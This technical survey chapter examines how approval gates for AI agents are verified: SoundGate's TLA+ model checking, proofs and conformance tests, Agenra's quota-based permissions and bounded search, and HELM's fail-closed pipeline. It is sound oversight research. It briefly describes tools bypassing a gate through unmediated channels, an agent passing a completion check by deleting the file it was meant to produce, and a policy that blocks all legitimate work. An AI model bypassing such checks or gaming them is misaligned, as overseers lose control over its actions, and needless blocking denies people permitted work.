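The last two columns follow from the rules. For each identity there are two possible submissions, with the approval flag on or off, and two possible decisions. An operator can also cancel or close each run. With r runs and k keys, there are 4rk + 2r operations, which any client can attempt in any state. For the largest search, multiplying the number of states by the number of operations gives just under 4.2 billion, which agrees with the number of states TLC reported generating. The search took about 29 minutes on 16 processor threads.

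### Why the largest search repeats one of 93 states

The three totals, 729 (27²), 804,357 (93³) and 74,805,201 (93⁴), are exact powers with the number of runs as the exponent. They would come out this way if each run moved through its own 27 or 93 states independently of the others.

The rules lead to the same numbers. With one run and one key, the gate can be in only nine situations:

| Run | Record for the key | Answer to a new submission |
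|---|---|---|
| Live | None | Release, or hold if the flag asks for approval |
| Live | Held | Keep holding |
| Live | Released | Refuse |
| Live | Rejected | Refuse |
| Cancelled | None | Refuse |
| Cancelled | Released | Refuse |
| Cancelled | Rejected | Refuse |
| Closed | Erased | Refuse |
| Closed after cancellation | Erased | Refuse |

In a live run with k keys, each key can have any of four records, which gives 4ᵏ states. Cancellation drops held actions, so each key in a cancelled run has one of three records, which gives 3ᵏ states. A closed run has no records left except whether an operator had cancelled it, which adds two more. The total for one run is therefore

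4ᵏ + 3ᵏ + 2,

which is 16 + 9 + 2 = 27 for two keys and 64 + 27 + 2 = 93 for three.

The exact powers show that every combination of single-run states is reachable, but they don't prove that an operation in one run can't disturb another. That follows from the rules, because each operation names a single run and reads and changes only that run's records. Khan relies on this independence when suggesting that a busy deployment could divide its runs among several gates that never communicate.

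The depth of the searches fits this explanation too. In the smallest model, the state farthest from the start is six operations away. Within one run, reaching the farthest state takes one operation for each of the k keys and then a cancellation, or k + 1 operations. Because the runs are independent, their distances add up. Two runs with two keys give 2 × 3 = 6, and four runs with three keys give 4 × 4 = 16, while TLC reported 17. *Model Checking Results Page*, from the help files for TLC's graphical interface, defines the depth as the length of the longest behaviour found, which accounts for the difference because a behaviour with 16 steps passes through 17 states. The match also implies that the gate records a rejection even for an action that nobody has submitted yet. If every rejection first needed a submission, the farthest state of the smallest model would be ten operations away.

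All four properties concern one run at a time, so any violation in the largest model would also appear in a model with one run and three keys. That model has 93 states and 14 operations, or 1,302 transitions, which a computer can check in a fraction of a second. The other three runs multiply the number of states, as the ten-bit clock beside the corridor did, but add no new kind of gate decision.

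The model still needs more than one run, because runs are independent only if the gate is correct. If the gate filed its records under the key alone, Khan explains, a manager who rejected a refund in one run would also block a refund with the same key in another, and a second held action would displace the first. This error cannot occur in a model with one run, but two runs are enough to expose any fault in which an operation on one run changes the records of another. A third or fourth run would matter only for faults that appear only with several runs at once, such as a hidden limit on how many actions the gate can hold.

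### The chance that TLC skipped a state

TLC identifies each state by a 64-bit fingerprint. If two different states have the same fingerprint, TLC treats the second as already explored and may miss a violation. Khan reports an estimated 0.0018 probability of such a collision in the largest search.

Markus Kuppe, a TLC developer who answered McCauliff's question on the users' forum, explained that TLC prints two estimates. The first is

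d × (g − d) / 2⁶⁴,

where d is the number of distinct states and g the number generated. The difference g − d counts the states that TLC discarded as already seen. Each of them could in principle have been a new state whose fingerprint matched one of the d in memory. For SoundGate's largest search, the formula gives about 0.017, or nine times Khan's figure. Khan was therefore probably quoting the second estimate, which TLC derives from the two closest fingerprints it actually stored.

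The first estimate is pessimistic here because almost all the discarded states were true repeats. The usual formula for the chance that any two of d random 64-bit numbers coincide is d²/2⁶⁵, which gives about 0.00015 for 75 million numbers.

An engineer who is still worried can repeat the search with a different fingerprint function. *Advanced Options Page*, another of the help files, says that TLC offers 64 of them. If two searches count different numbers of states, at least one had a collision. If the counts agree, the remaining risk is roughly the square of the risk in one search, or about three in a million using Khan's estimate.

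SoundGate does not need a second search to rule out fingerprint collisions, because a formula gives the number of reachable states, 93⁴. If two states had shared a fingerprint, TLC would have counted fewer. It counted exactly 93⁴, so it visited every reachable state.

### Comparing the model with the running gate

TLC searched a description in TLA+, but the program that holds back payments is written in Rust. In *Conformance Checking at MongoDB*, Davis asks how a team can tell whether its code conforms to its TLA+ specification, and how to keep the two consistent as the code changes. Many projects leave this question open. For example, the *formal verification* documentation for Moltbot, an AI agent, warns that the TLA+ models may drift from the TypeScript code.

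Engineers can test whether a program matches its specification by recording what the program does and checking whether the specification allows it. *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications* (2024) describes additions to TLC for this purpose. The developers of etcd, a widely used distributed key-value store, adopted them. A more detailed recording gives a more reliable verdict but takes more work to produce. The method in *OmniLink* (2026) does not require the program, its logging statements or the model to be trustworthy, because validation fails if any of them are inconsistent with each other.

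They can also replay sequences from the model in the program. *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024) reports that doing this revealed mismatched message types, wrong branches and wrong assignments to variables. The paper acknowledges that the test is unsound, because a program can also do things that its model leaves out, and the replayed sequences may never trigger them.

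The test program sends each operation to both the real gate and a built-in executable version of the model, then compares their answers and all five records. This is possible because the gate has few operations and always gives the same answer to the same sequence of requests. Khan ran this comparison in three ways.

The first test covered the entire model for two runs and two keys. The test program visited all 729 states and tried all 20 operations in each, and the gate and the model agreed on all 14,580 transitions. TLC had also found 729 states when it separately checked the TLA+ description, which is some evidence that the executable model and the TLA+ model follow the same rules.

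That comparison could miss a fault that depends on how the gate reached a state. If the code kept a leftover value outside the five records, the gate could behave differently after two histories that led to the same visible state. Khan's second comparison addressed this for short histories by trying every possible sequence of five operations (20⁵, or 3.2 million), and again found no differences.

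Khan tested longer histories with random sequences. The test program sent 12 million operations to a gate with eight runs and six keys, in 200,000 sequences of about 60 operations each. The gate and the model never disagreed, so Khan calculates, with 95 per cent confidence, that they differ on fewer than one operation in four million. This figure applies to operations drawn in the same way as the test's. An attacker, or an agent that behaves unusually, might produce sequences that the random generator almost never does.

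None of these comparisons would catch a mistake that Khan made in both the model and the code, like the misplaced hazard in the warehouse. That risk is smaller here because the four properties are separate from the model's rules, and TLC checked the model against conditions that imply those properties.

### Five deliberate faults

Khan planted five faults in the gate, one at a time, to find out whether the comparison could fail. One swapped the answers for release and rejection, and another reversed the check for duplicates. The remaining three weakened the checks for cancelled and closed runs, so that the gate refused only if a run was both cancelled and closed.

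The comparison over 729 states caught four of the five weakened checks. The fifth was in the code that handles a decision about a held action, which checks again whether the run is cancelled or closed. Cancelling or closing a run already drops everything the gate was holding for it, so when a later decision arrives, nothing is on hold and the code takes a different path. Weakening this check therefore makes no difference to any sequence of operations.

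Khan caught the fifth fault with Loom, a tool that runs a small Rust program under every possible interleaving of its threads. In the Loom tests, two threads use the real gate at the same time. Khan also used Loom to check that only one decision takes effect when two people decide on the same held action at once, and that a late request from a cancelled run always fails.

The result for the fifth fault is puzzling. According to Khan, a lock lets the gate handle only one operation at a time. If the lock covers each whole operation, two threads can only produce orders of operations that a single thread could also produce, and the first comparison had already covered those. So either the gate releases the lock partway through a decision, or the Loom test puts the gate into a state that the real server never reaches. If the gate does release the lock early, the single-threaded tests would miss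 some of its real behaviour, and the Loom tests would matter more than their small number suggests.

The exercise uses only five faults, which cover the main decision points in the code and little else. It does show that the comparison can detect faults, which a perfect score alone could not show.

### Real defects

The work also turned up faults that Khan had not planted. In an early version, an agent could submit an action that needed approval, then submit it again with the approval flag off while the gate was still holding it. The gate released the action but left the original request on hold. If a person later approved that request, the gate released the action a second time. The first release was at least as serious, because it happened before anyone had decided. A random test found this fault, and Khan fixed it by making the gate keep holding any action it already holds (step 4 above).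 Khan's published pseudocode omits that step, so an exact implementation of it would have the same fault.

TLC found another flaw. If a person rejected an action that the gate had already released, the gate also added it to the rejected record, so its records contradicted each other. The rejection came too late to stop the action, but anyone reading the records afterwards could have concluded that the action never happened. The proof tool Verus, which Khan used on a model that follows the Rust code line by line, flagged the same step. The corrected gate refuses any decision about an action it has already released.

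Elsewhere, Khan credits the verification work with finding two different defects. In one, a key used in one run overwrote the same key in another. In the other, the gate took steps in the wrong order when it erased a closed run's records. Khan's accounts of the two defects don't agree, so it is hard to say how many faults each method found. But the two faults described earlier need only one run and one key, and the overwritten key needs two runs, so the 729-state model was already large enough to contain all three.

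### A proof for any number of runs and keys

Khan also proved the gate's invariants with TLAPS, a system that checks proofs about TLA+ descriptions. TLAPS divided the proof into 68 small logical claims, called obligations, and confirmed them all. The proof uses the same description that TLC searched, but it applies to arbitrary sets of runs and keys, while TLC can check only specific sets, such as four runs and three keys.

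The proof rests on an inductive invariant with three parts:

1. No identity is in both the released and the rejected record.
2. No identity that the gate is holding is in either of those records.
3. A closed run has no held, released or rejected identities.

All three parts are true at the start, when the records are empty, and the proof shows that every kind of operation preserves them.

When a person approves a held action, its identity enters the released record, which would break part 1 if the identity were also in the rejected record. Part 2 rules this out for a held action, which part 1 alone doesn't. Part 3 covers closure, which erases the record of what the gate has released. Without that record, step 2 of the algorithm can't recognise a duplicate, so the gate has to refuse everything from the closed run at step 1. The four properties follow from the invariant and the gate's rules.

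Because the invariant has been proved, a search with five runs or ten keys would add nothing to what is known about it. The earlier searches were still useful because TLC returned the late rejection as a concrete sequence of steps, whereas a failed proof doesn't show whether the design or the proof is at fault.

The proof applies to the TLA+ description, so it too depends on the comparison with the code. Khan tried to verify the Rust program directly with Kani, a bounded model checker for Rust, but the analysis never got past the standard library's data structures to the gate's own logic. Verus confirmed all 11 items Khan gave it, but those also concern a model. The evidence for the program itself consists of tests, some of them exhaustive within small limits.

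### Whether the gate releases what it should

All four properties forbid releases, so a gate that refused every request would satisfy them. Much of the evidence that SoundGate also lets legitimate actions through is in the table of nine situations. In a live run, the gate releases a new action that needs no approval. If the action needs approval, the gate holds it until a person approves it. The gate refuses a request only if the action has already gone ahead, a person has turned it down, or the run is over. The test program compared refusals as well as releases, and the Rust program gave the same answers in all 729 states.

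Khan also ran the gate on customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a public test for agents that use tools. In 20 retail episodes, the agent submitted 20 actions that changed data. A program approved each one immediately, and the gate released all of them, with a typical delay of about a millisecond. The agent's score differed with and without the gate in eight episodes, and was higher with the gate in three of them. Because the gate refused nothing, Khan attributes the differences to randomness in the models. Twenty episodes are too few to rule out a small effect on success.

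The rule against duplicates can block an action that was approved but never carried out. Suppose the gate records a release on disk and then crashes before its answer reaches the tool. The tool has not acted, so it sends the request again after the restart, and the gate rejects it as a duplicate. Khan presents this as the safe outcome because the gate never releases an action twice. But an approved payment may then never happen unless somebody notices and submits it under a new key.

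### What the guarantee assumes

The most important assumption is complete mediation, which means that every tool acts only after the gate has released that particular action. Khan's guarantee is that if this assumption holds, the four properties hold for what happens in the world.

The simplest way to make a tool request approval from the gate is to wrap it in 22 lines of Python. In a large codebase, it may be hard to find every tool that needs a wrapper. If a developer misses one, that tool will run without approval, and nothing will report the omission. Khan supplies a program that looks for unwrapped tools, but it misses indirect calls.

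A stronger arrangement uses the operating system to restrict each tool's process so that the gate is the only network address it can reach. A tool without a wrapper then gets an error the first time it tries to act, which alerts the developer. Khan tested this arrangement with five agent frameworks. It covers emails, payments and other actions that go over the network, but not actions a tool triggers by writing a file that another program reads and acts on. For files and other local channels, Khan adds further restrictions on the process. In a trial, these blocked all three local channels that an unwrapped tool had used to bypass the gate. All of these mechanisms are specific to Linux, and the arrangement relies on the operating system instead of on the developer remembering to wrap every tool.

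The gate also relies on each action having its own key, which must stay the same when an agent retries the action. If an agent retries a payment under a new key, the gate treats it as a new action and can release it, so the customer may pay twice even though the gate released no key twice. This could happen if a deployment computes keys from an action's details and the agent changes a word in the payment's description. If two different actions share a key, the gate refuses the second.

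SoundGate also does not check whether the approval flag is set correctly. If a developer marks large payments as needing no approval, the gate releases them at once. It requires a cryptographic signature on each decision, so an outsider cannot forge an approval, but it cannot detect that an approver was careless or had lost control of the signing secret. Each release covers only one step of a longer process, so if a person approves the authorisation of a payment and later rejects its collection, the authorisation still stands.

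Khan lists what the gate relies on without proof, including the Rust compiler and standard library, the lock, the network connection and the disk. Faults in most of these would lose or delay a request but release nothing. If the standard library returned the wrong contents of a record, the gate could release something, and the comparison with the model would reveal the fault only if the tests happened to trigger it.

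### Why the proof doesn't promise a decision

Liveness properties require that something eventually happens. The one that matters to a user of SoundGate is that every held action eventually gets a decision. Khan leaves it out of the proof because it depends on the approver, whom the gate cannot force to answer. An engineer could add an assumption to the model that someone always decides, but TLC would then be confirming little more than the assumption. *Multi-Grained Specifications* also omits liveness, for the more practical reason that it is hard to test by comparing a model with code.

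To avoid waiting indefinitely, a deployment can add a separate program that rejects any action still on hold after a deadline. Khan tested one with a deadline of half a second. The gate refused the expired action from then on, even when a valid approval arrived late, and it released another action that a person had approved in time.

In the TLA+ model, a decision of either kind can arrive at any moment, so the searches and the proof already cover a program that sends rejections on a timer. If that program crashes, the action stays on hold, which may be inconvenient but breaks none of the four properties.

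## Agenra, a permission gate with quotas that run out

SoundGate treats every action separately, so releasing one payment doesn't use up anything another payment needs. Other permissions can be used only a limited number of times. An operator might let an agent delete two files or send one email, and if the gate allows a harmless call, the remaining quota may be too small for a later call that the task depends on.

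In *AgentFlow* (August 2026), Shivakumar, Priya and Gao described a gate for tool-using agents, and they call it Agenra in the revised version. They wrote its core in Lean, a programming language that also lets a computer check proofs about the code.

### How a call uses up a permission

A permission in Agenra names an action, the resources it covers, the arguments a call may contain and a quota, which is the number of times an agent can use it. The permissions stand in a fixed order. When an agent proposes a call, the gate works through these steps:

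1. List the call's effects. An email to two recipients has two effects, even if both addresses are the same.
2. For each effect, find the earliest permission in the list that covers it and has quota left, and reserve one unit.
3. If any effect finds no permission, cancel all the reservations and refuse the call.
4. Apply the remaining rules, such as a ban on sending confidential data. If the call passes, deduct the reserved units and let the tool run.

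The rule in step 2 is called first-fit allocation. The gate keeps one list of permissions from the user and another from the application, and it allows a call only if permissions in both lists cover it. It deducts the units before the tool runs and doesn't restore them if the tool fails, so a failed email still counts against the quota.

### Two files and a widened permission

Suppose an agent may delete file B once and file A once, with the permission for B listed first. It deletes A using the permission for A, then deletes B using the permission for B. Now suppose the operator makes the policy more generous by widening the permission for B to cover either file, and the agent makes the same two requests with both permissions unused. When it asks to delete A, the gate uses up the widened permission, which comes first and covers A. Only the permission for A is left, so the gate refuses the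 request to delete B.

| Deletions requested | Original permissions (B once, then A once) | Widened permissions (A or B once, then A once) |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | Both admitted | A admitted, B blocked |
| B, then A | Both admitted | Both admitted |
| A, then A again | Repeat blocked | Both admitted |
| B, then B again | Repeat blocked | Repeat blocked |

If the agent requests both deletions in one call that lists A before B, the gate refuses the whole call and neither file is deleted.

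An engineer could easily miss the loss, because the widened list covers every request that the original covered, and at the start of a task the gate allows either file to be deleted. A trial run that happens to delete B before A also succeeds. Shivakumar and colleagues also saw the loss in live trials with agents built on the language models Qwen and Hermes.

Completeness therefore has two meanings for a gate with quotas. The gate is complete for single calls if it admits every call covered by a permission with quota left. First-fit always meets this standard, and refusing to delete B is consistent with it because no permission with quota left covers B. The gate is complete for workflows if it admits every sequence of calls that can be assigned to permissions within their quotas. First-fit fails this test, because counting A against the permission for A would have left the widened permission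 free for B.

First-fit loses the deletion of B because it counts the deletion of A against the wrong permission. The new double deletion of A has a different cause. The operator has granted two deletions of A, so a cleverer allocator would also admit both. Only a separate limit on each file would prevent the double deletion.

Moving the narrower permission to the front would restore B. This works whenever, of any two permissions that overlap, one contains the other. Using up the narrower permission first loses nothing, because the wider one can serve any later call that the narrower one could have served.

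### Why no allocator can complete every workflow

Reordering doesn't help when two permissions overlap and neither contains the other. Suppose one permission allows a single use of A or B, and another allows a single use of A or C. The workflow "A, then B" is feasible only if the gate charges A to the permission for A or C, while "A, then C" is feasible only if it charges A to the permission for A or B.

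Both workflows begin with A, so a deterministic gate has the same input in both when it must charge one of the permissions, and it makes the same choice. If it charges the permission for A or B, it can't admit B later, and if it charges the other, it can't admit C. Any deterministic rule therefore fails one of two workflows that the permissions allow. A gate that chooses at random would still fail at least one of them half the time or more.

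Shivakumar and colleagues checked this argument in Lean and credit it to work on music licences. In *Managing Digital Rights using Linear Logic*, Barth and Mitchell (2006) studied players that decide, as each song starts, which of the listener's rights to use up. They proved that every method of making this choice song by song sometimes refuses a song under a more flexible licence that it would allow under a stricter one.

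In one example, a listener has one play of any of the songs a, b and c, and one play of song d that expires on a set date. The music player uses dated rights first. Widening the dated right to cover either a or d raises the number of permitted sequences of up to two plays from 11 to 15 (counting the empty one), but the listener can no longer play a and then d, because the player uses the dated right on a and the remaining right doesn't cover d.

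Advertising websites face the same problem when they assign each page view to an advertiser without knowing who will visit next. *Online bipartite matching with imperfect advice* (Choo, Gouleakis and colleagues, 2024) uses the same pair of overlapping choices to show that no deterministic method can guarantee more than about half of the matches that would be possible if every visit were known in advance. First-fit does guarantee half. Take the largest set of calls that could be admitted if all the calls were known in advance. First-fit either admits a call in that set or refuses it because its permission has gone to another call. Each call that first-fit admits therefore accounts for at most two calls in the set: itself and the one that needed the permission it took.

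That guarantee is less useful for agents than for advertisers. A website that fills half its ad slots still earns about half the money, but an agent that completes half the steps of a bank transfer may have achieved nothing or left problems that someone has to fix.

The impossibility proof assumes that the gate has no information about what will arrive later and can't change an earlier charge, so a designer can avoid the result by dropping either condition. Barth and Mitchell let the player revise its past decisions. In the example above, the gate would move the earlier charge for A to the permission for A or C when B arrives, and then admit B. Agenra doesn't do this, as Shivakumar and colleagues prefer to have the written order of the permissions determine every charge.

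If the gate has the whole workflow in advance, it can protect the later steps. *The Bi-Objective Workflow Satisfiability Problem and Workflow Resiliency* (2015) describes a system that lets a user perform a step only if that user is authorised and the remaining steps can still be assigned to authorised people. An agent could similarly declare its plan in advance, but that plan may change. Choo and colleagues prove that a method that achieves the best possible result when its forecast is right cannot guarantee more than half of the best possible result when the forecast is wrong.

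### Checking a change to the permissions

Since some losses are unavoidable, Shivakumar's group asks the narrower question of whether a policy change loses any workflow that the gate used to admit. A change preserves workflows if every sequence of calls that succeeds under the old permissions also succeeds under the new ones, given the same tool results.

Three kinds of edit are always safe in this sense. An operator can append a permission to the end of the list, raise a quota, or swap two neighbouring permissions that never cover the same call. Appending is safe because the gate uses the new permission only for calls it would otherwise refuse.

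For raised quotas, the proof compares the old and new lists after every call. It shows that if each permission in the new list has at least as many units left as its counterpart in the old one, this is still true after the next call. If the call uses the same permission under both lists, both versions lose a unit and the comparison still holds. If it uses an earlier permission under the new list, the old version of that permission must have been empty, or first-fit would have chosen it, so the new version can lose a unit without falling below the old. The new list therefore never runs out sooner. Widening the permission for B breaks this argument because it changes which calls the permission covers.

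Other edits may preserve workflows for reasons specific to the policy. For those, a Python program generates a candidate table that pairs old quota levels with new ones, and Lean checks that every call the old policy admits leads from one pair in the table to another. If neither method succeeds, the result is inconclusive.

Shivakumar and colleagues tried this on 51 revisions, which covered all 24 orderings of a four-permission policy as well as edits to quotas, resources, arguments and other parts. To establish the right answers, they wrote a separate program with its own rules for matching and charging permissions. It explored every sequence of calls that the gate would admit, which is possible because the quotas are finite and so every sequence ends.

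According to that program, 21 revisions preserved all workflows and 30 lost at least one. Agenra certified all of the first group, 16 through the three safe kinds of edit and five through tables of quota levels. It certified none of the other 30, and the team replayed a lost workflow on the gate for each one.

The proofs guarantee the zero, so that result mainly tests the code around them. The 21 out of 21 is more informative, because nothing guarantees that the method will recognise every harmless revision. For instance, it can reject one because of quota levels that no real call would produce. The authors wrote the revisions themselves, and they warn that the result is not evidence of completeness and that the revisions are not a representative sample of real maintenance.

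One change came from an outside software project, Dyad, which raised its free allowance from five messages to ten. Agenra certified the increase. If each message can go to either of two chats, the old quota allows 63 message sequences and the new one allows 2,047, including all of the old ones. Agenra's model doesn't match Dyad exactly, because Dyad refunds failed messages and renews the allowance after a time, and the model does neither.

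A revision can preserve every required workflow and still be unsafe. In a smaller set of eight policies based on the two-file example, four changes kept all six required workflows but also allowed something forbidden. For example, appending another permission for A keeps all six workflows but lets the agent delete A twice.

### Searching every run up to a length

When no certificate settles the question, Agenra's analyser searches from a fresh task. It tries every call the agent could make, with every result the tools could return and every approval a human reviewer could give, up to a chosen number of events. Each admitted call and each approval counts as one event. Refused calls don't count because they change nothing.

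The search runs the same Lean functions as the gate, except that it uses listed results instead of calling real tools. SoundGate needed millions of comparisons to check its model against its code, whereas Agenra uses the same code for the central decisions in both the search and the gate. The proof does not cover the Python program that translates policies and calls the tools.

Let s₀ be the starting state, k the bound and R the set of states that a completed search returns. The theorem, which Lean has checked, is

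s ∈ R ⇔ s is reachable from s₀ within k events of the supplied model.

The right-to-left direction means that if R contains no bad state, no run of up to k events reaches one. Every violation the search reports can also happen in the model, which follows from the left-to-right direction.

The theorem applies only to the "supplied model", for which someone has to list the results each tool can return. If the real directory service returns an answer that isn't on the list, the theorem does not cover what follows. It also does not cover anything after k events, whereas SoundGate's searches had no limit on run length.

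### Safe, vacuous or inconclusive

The analyser asks two questions about the states it finds. The "Bad" query describes a violation, and the "Useful" query describes something that the agent is supposed to achieve. Together they determine the verdict:

| Outcome of the search | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A run reaches a bad state | Violation, with the run as evidence |
| No bad state, and at least one useful run | BOUNDED_SAFE |
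| No bad state and no useful run | VACUOUS |
| Search ran out of time or budget, or hit an error | INCONCLUSIVE |
| Policy uses features the analyser can't handle | UNSUPPORTED |

The "Useful" query catches gates that block everything. One such gate appears in *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), which used a language model to turn written company policies into gates for customer-service agents. The model turned an instruction to authenticate the user before doing anything into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated. The rule also blocked the two tools that perform authentication, so no user could be authenticated and every tool stayed blocked.

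NOMOS now stops such a rule from blocking the tools that would satisfy it. But it checks one rule at a time, so two rules can still block each other's tools. A search for a useful run would also find that deadlock, because it applies all the rules together.

Model checking has long had a related problem with specifications that hold trivially. Simmonds, Davies and colleagues give the example of "every request is eventually acknowledged", which holds in any system where nobody makes a request, in *Exploiting Resolution Proofs to Speed Up LTL Vacuity Detection for BMC*. Their method tests whether each part of the specification affects the verdict. Agenra's method is more direct, but the engineer has to describe what counts as useful.

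Vacuous checks can also let bad work through. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, examined gates that check whether an agent has finished a task. In their own published catalogue, they found 47 gates that had passed review but that a worker could satisfy by deleting the file it was supposed to produce, since the gate then had nothing to check.

Requiring only one useful run is a low standard, and the widened deletion policy meets it because deleting B before A still works. In another NOMOS policy, a rule for a telephone company refused 47 of 49 payment requests from conversations that had ended successfully, but either of the remaining two could have met the standard. BOUNDED_SAFE means that the agent can do something worthwhile within the bound, which is much weaker than completeness for workflows.

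### Sending one report

The largest search in the Agenra study concerns an assistant that has to email a report to Alice. The report is confidential, so the Sanitize tool must first produce a public version. Alice's address has to come from the company directory, a reviewer must approve the exact message, and the assistant may send only one message. The assistant has six tools, each with a quota of one: Read, Sanitize, Lookup, Extract (which can take the address out of the directory's answer), Send, and one that fetches untrusted content.

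The "Bad" query searches for any email whose text did not come from Sanitize, or that goes to another address, lacks approval or follows an earlier email. The modelled reviewer approves whatever the assistant proposes, so human judgement does not help the gate block the wrong text.

The search returns VACUOUS at bounds of four and five events, although nothing is wrong with the gate. The shortest delivery probably takes six events: read the report, sanitise it, look up Alice, extract her address, get approval and send. At a bound of six, the search finds a delivery and returns BOUNDED_SAFE. VACUOUS can therefore mean either that the gate blocks all useful work or that the search stopped too early. To tell which, an engineer needs to know how many events the task takes.

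| Bound | Emails allowed | States visited | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 66,575 | 0.8 seconds | BOUNDED_SAFE |
| 8 | 1 | 12,334,711 | 154 seconds | BOUNDED_SAFE |
| 8 | 2 | 12,334,747 | 159 seconds | Violation |

The team also deliberately weakened the policy by dropping the rule about Sanitize, allowing other recipients or removing the approval. Each change produced a violation, which they reproduced with the real tools. No search would have revealed that the policy doesn't restrict what goes into Sanitize, because the "Bad" query doesn't cover that either.

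The last row of the table shows that a search with a short bound can miss a second email. With a quota of two, the assistant can get a fresh approval and send the report again, which takes eight events in all, two more than the first delivery. At bound 6, a search of the same faulty policy would have found the first delivery but no second email, and returned BOUNDED_SAFE. At bound 8, raising the quota added only 36 visits to more than 12 million, and each of those 36 must be a run that ends with a second email.

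### How fast the search grows

Going from six events to eight multiplied the number of visits by about 185, or a factor of 13.6 per added event. If growth continued at that rate, a search to bound 10 would make about 2.3 billion visits and take about eight hours at the measured speed of 80,000 visits a second. This estimate extrapolates from only two points, so the true figure could be very different.

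The search grows so quickly partly because it never merges states. The assistant can read and sanitise the report before, after or in between looking up Alice and extracting her address, which gives six possible orders. All six leave the assistant with the same text and address, but the analyser treats them as separate histories and continues from each. TLC would merge them if the model recorded only the current situation. Agenra keeps the history because some of its rules refer to the order of earlier calls.

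To save memory, a "streaming" version of the search discards each history after examining it. This cuts memory use at bound 6 from 118 to 35 megabytes, and memory use is still 35 megabytes at bound 8. The version that keeps every history exceeds its limit of 250,000 states at bound 7, so its verdict is INCONCLUSIVE. Streaming doesn't reduce the number of visits, though, and Shivakumar and colleagues conclude that the method suits only small workflows. Adding data sources also makes the search reach its limit sooner. In a set of smaller searches limited to 2,000 states, those on models with four sources reached the limit at bound 6, and those on models with eight reached it at bound 5.

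Searching beyond bound 8 would be pointless for the report policy, because its quotas create what *Semi-Automated Modular Formal Verification of Critical Software* (2024) calls a "completeness threshold", a run length beyond which no new violation can appear. Each of the six permissions allows one use, so no run can contain more than six tool calls. A forbidden email needs at most one approval, and deleting any unused approvals from the run would not make the email allowed. Every possible violation therefore has a version with at most seven events, and the search to bound 8 covered all of those. The team claims safety only within the bound, but for this policy and this model of the tools, the result holds for runs of any length.

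Larger quotas raise the threshold, and each additional event multiplies the work by more than ten, so the search soon can't reach it. Agenra also accepts unlimited quotas, and the argument doesn't hold for those. *Tether* (2026), a policy engine that monitors agents at the operating-system level, avoids the bound by using induction. A language model tries to write a proof that no sequence of actions, however long, reaches a bad state, and Lean checks the proof.

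## Approval pipelines and agent protocols checked in TLA+

TLC has no counterpart to Agenra's VACUOUS verdict. It reports only whether the invariants hold, so an engineer who also wants to know whether a gate allows useful actions has to check that separately.

### A pipeline of six checks

HELM, made by Mindburn Labs, is a firewall between an AI agent's tool calls and the systems those calls would affect. According to Mindburn Labs' *HELM AI Kernel* (2026), it answers each call with ALLOW, DENY or ESCALATE. When it escalates, HELM stops and requests more facts, a policy or human approval. The company wants HELM to fail closed, meaning a missing policy or a crashed check must never count as permission.

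On 29 April 2026, Mindburn Labs ran TLC on a model of the part that decides. Six checks, called Freeze, Context, Identity, Egress, Threat and Delegation, examine each action. Each check is in one of four states (PENDING, PASS, DENY or ERROR), and the pipeline's overall verdict is PENDING, ALLOW or DENY. A switch can freeze the whole system, and a counter limits the model to three actions. TLC visited 32,775 distinct states, left none unexplored, and found no violation of four invariants:

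- FailClosed: if any check is in ERROR, the verdict is not ALLOW.
- DefaultDeny: if any check is still PENDING, the verdict is not ALLOW.
- AllowRequiresUnanimity: if the verdict is ALLOW, every check is at PASS.
- FreezeOverride: if the system is frozen, the verdict is not ALLOW.

AllowRequiresUnanimity implies both FailClosed and DefaultDeny, because a check at PASS is neither pending nor in error. The four invariants therefore reduce to one rule:

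verdict = ALLOW ⇒ every check is at PASS and the system is not frozen.

This rule restricts only the states in which the verdict is ALLOW. A pipeline that never allows anything has no such states, so it satisfies all four invariants. The check therefore covers soundness but not completeness.

### Only four states put the rule to the test

Six checks with four possible states each have 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations. The freeze switch has two positions and the counter has four values (0 to 3), so the total is 4,096 × 2 × 4 = 32,768, seven fewer than TLC found.

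The product leaves out the verdict, which the other variables mostly determine. Mindburn's description doesn't give every step of the model, but a simple set of rules would account for the seven missing states. Under these rules, a denial, an error or a freeze sets the verdict to DENY at once. When all six checks have passed, the verdict stays at PENDING until a separate step changes it to ALLOW, which adds four states, one for each value of the counter. After a decision, the model resets the checks and the verdict to PENDING for the next action but leaves any freeze in place. This adds three more states, one for each counter value from 1 to 3. With small further assumptions about frozen checks and the last action, the same rules also reproduce the other two numbers TLC printed, 171,825 states generated and a depth of 14.

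If this reconstruction is right, the verdict is ALLOW in only 4 of the 32,775 states, and the invariants hold trivially in the other 32,771. Model checking can find little even in those four, because the model lets the pipeline move to ALLOW only after every check has passed, which is almost the same as the invariant, as with the corridor gate and its specification. The search could still find one real mistake, where a freeze arrives after the verdict but the verdict stays at ALLOW. In a running system, however, the action may already have been sent by then, and the model does not include timing or concurrency.

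If an engineer deleted the step that changes the verdict to ALLOW, TLC would visit 32,771 states and again report no error. A simple way to catch this is to add an invariant that should fail, "the verdict is never ALLOW", and confirm that TLC finds a counterexample. The shortest one would have seven steps: six passes and then the verdict. Another invariant could rule out wrongful refusals by requiring that the verdict is not DENY when every check is at PASS and the system is not frozen. Mindburn's listed properties include neither invariant.

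Mindburn Labs is open about how little the result covers. The company says that the check does not prove:

- that the production code, written in Go, is correct
- that the descriptions of connected tools are correct
- that the cryptography behind HELM's signed records is sound
- that the threat check recognises threats
- that the policies contain no mistakes
- that the pipeline eventually reaches a decision, in runs of unlimited length
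- that every combination of customers, identities, policies and delegated agents is safe

The model also leaves out storage failures and caches. It has no ESCALATE verdict, so it does not cover the case in which HELM waits for a person, which was the whole subject of the SoundGate searches.

### Models that are supposed to fail

Many of the TLA+ models for Moltbot, the AI agent now called OpenClaw, have a "negative" version with a realistic bug that the developers expect TLC to find. This guards against checks that pass even when the model has a bug.

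One of these pairs concerns requests from new contacts who want to message the agent. The claim is that the number of waiting requests never exceeds a limit, even if several arrive at once. In the negative twin, the program counts the waiting requests in one step and stores the new one in a later step. When only one place is left, the program can then check two requests before storing either, accept both, and exceed the limit. Other pairs cover the reuse of an old approval and the merging of two people's private conversations.

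When a twin fails, the model is detailed enough to contain the bug and the invariant excludes it, but the correct version might still never admit a new contact.

### A gate for keystrokes

In *RECEIPT*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) checked a protocol in both directions. The protocol handles commands that stop to ask a question when nobody is there to reply.

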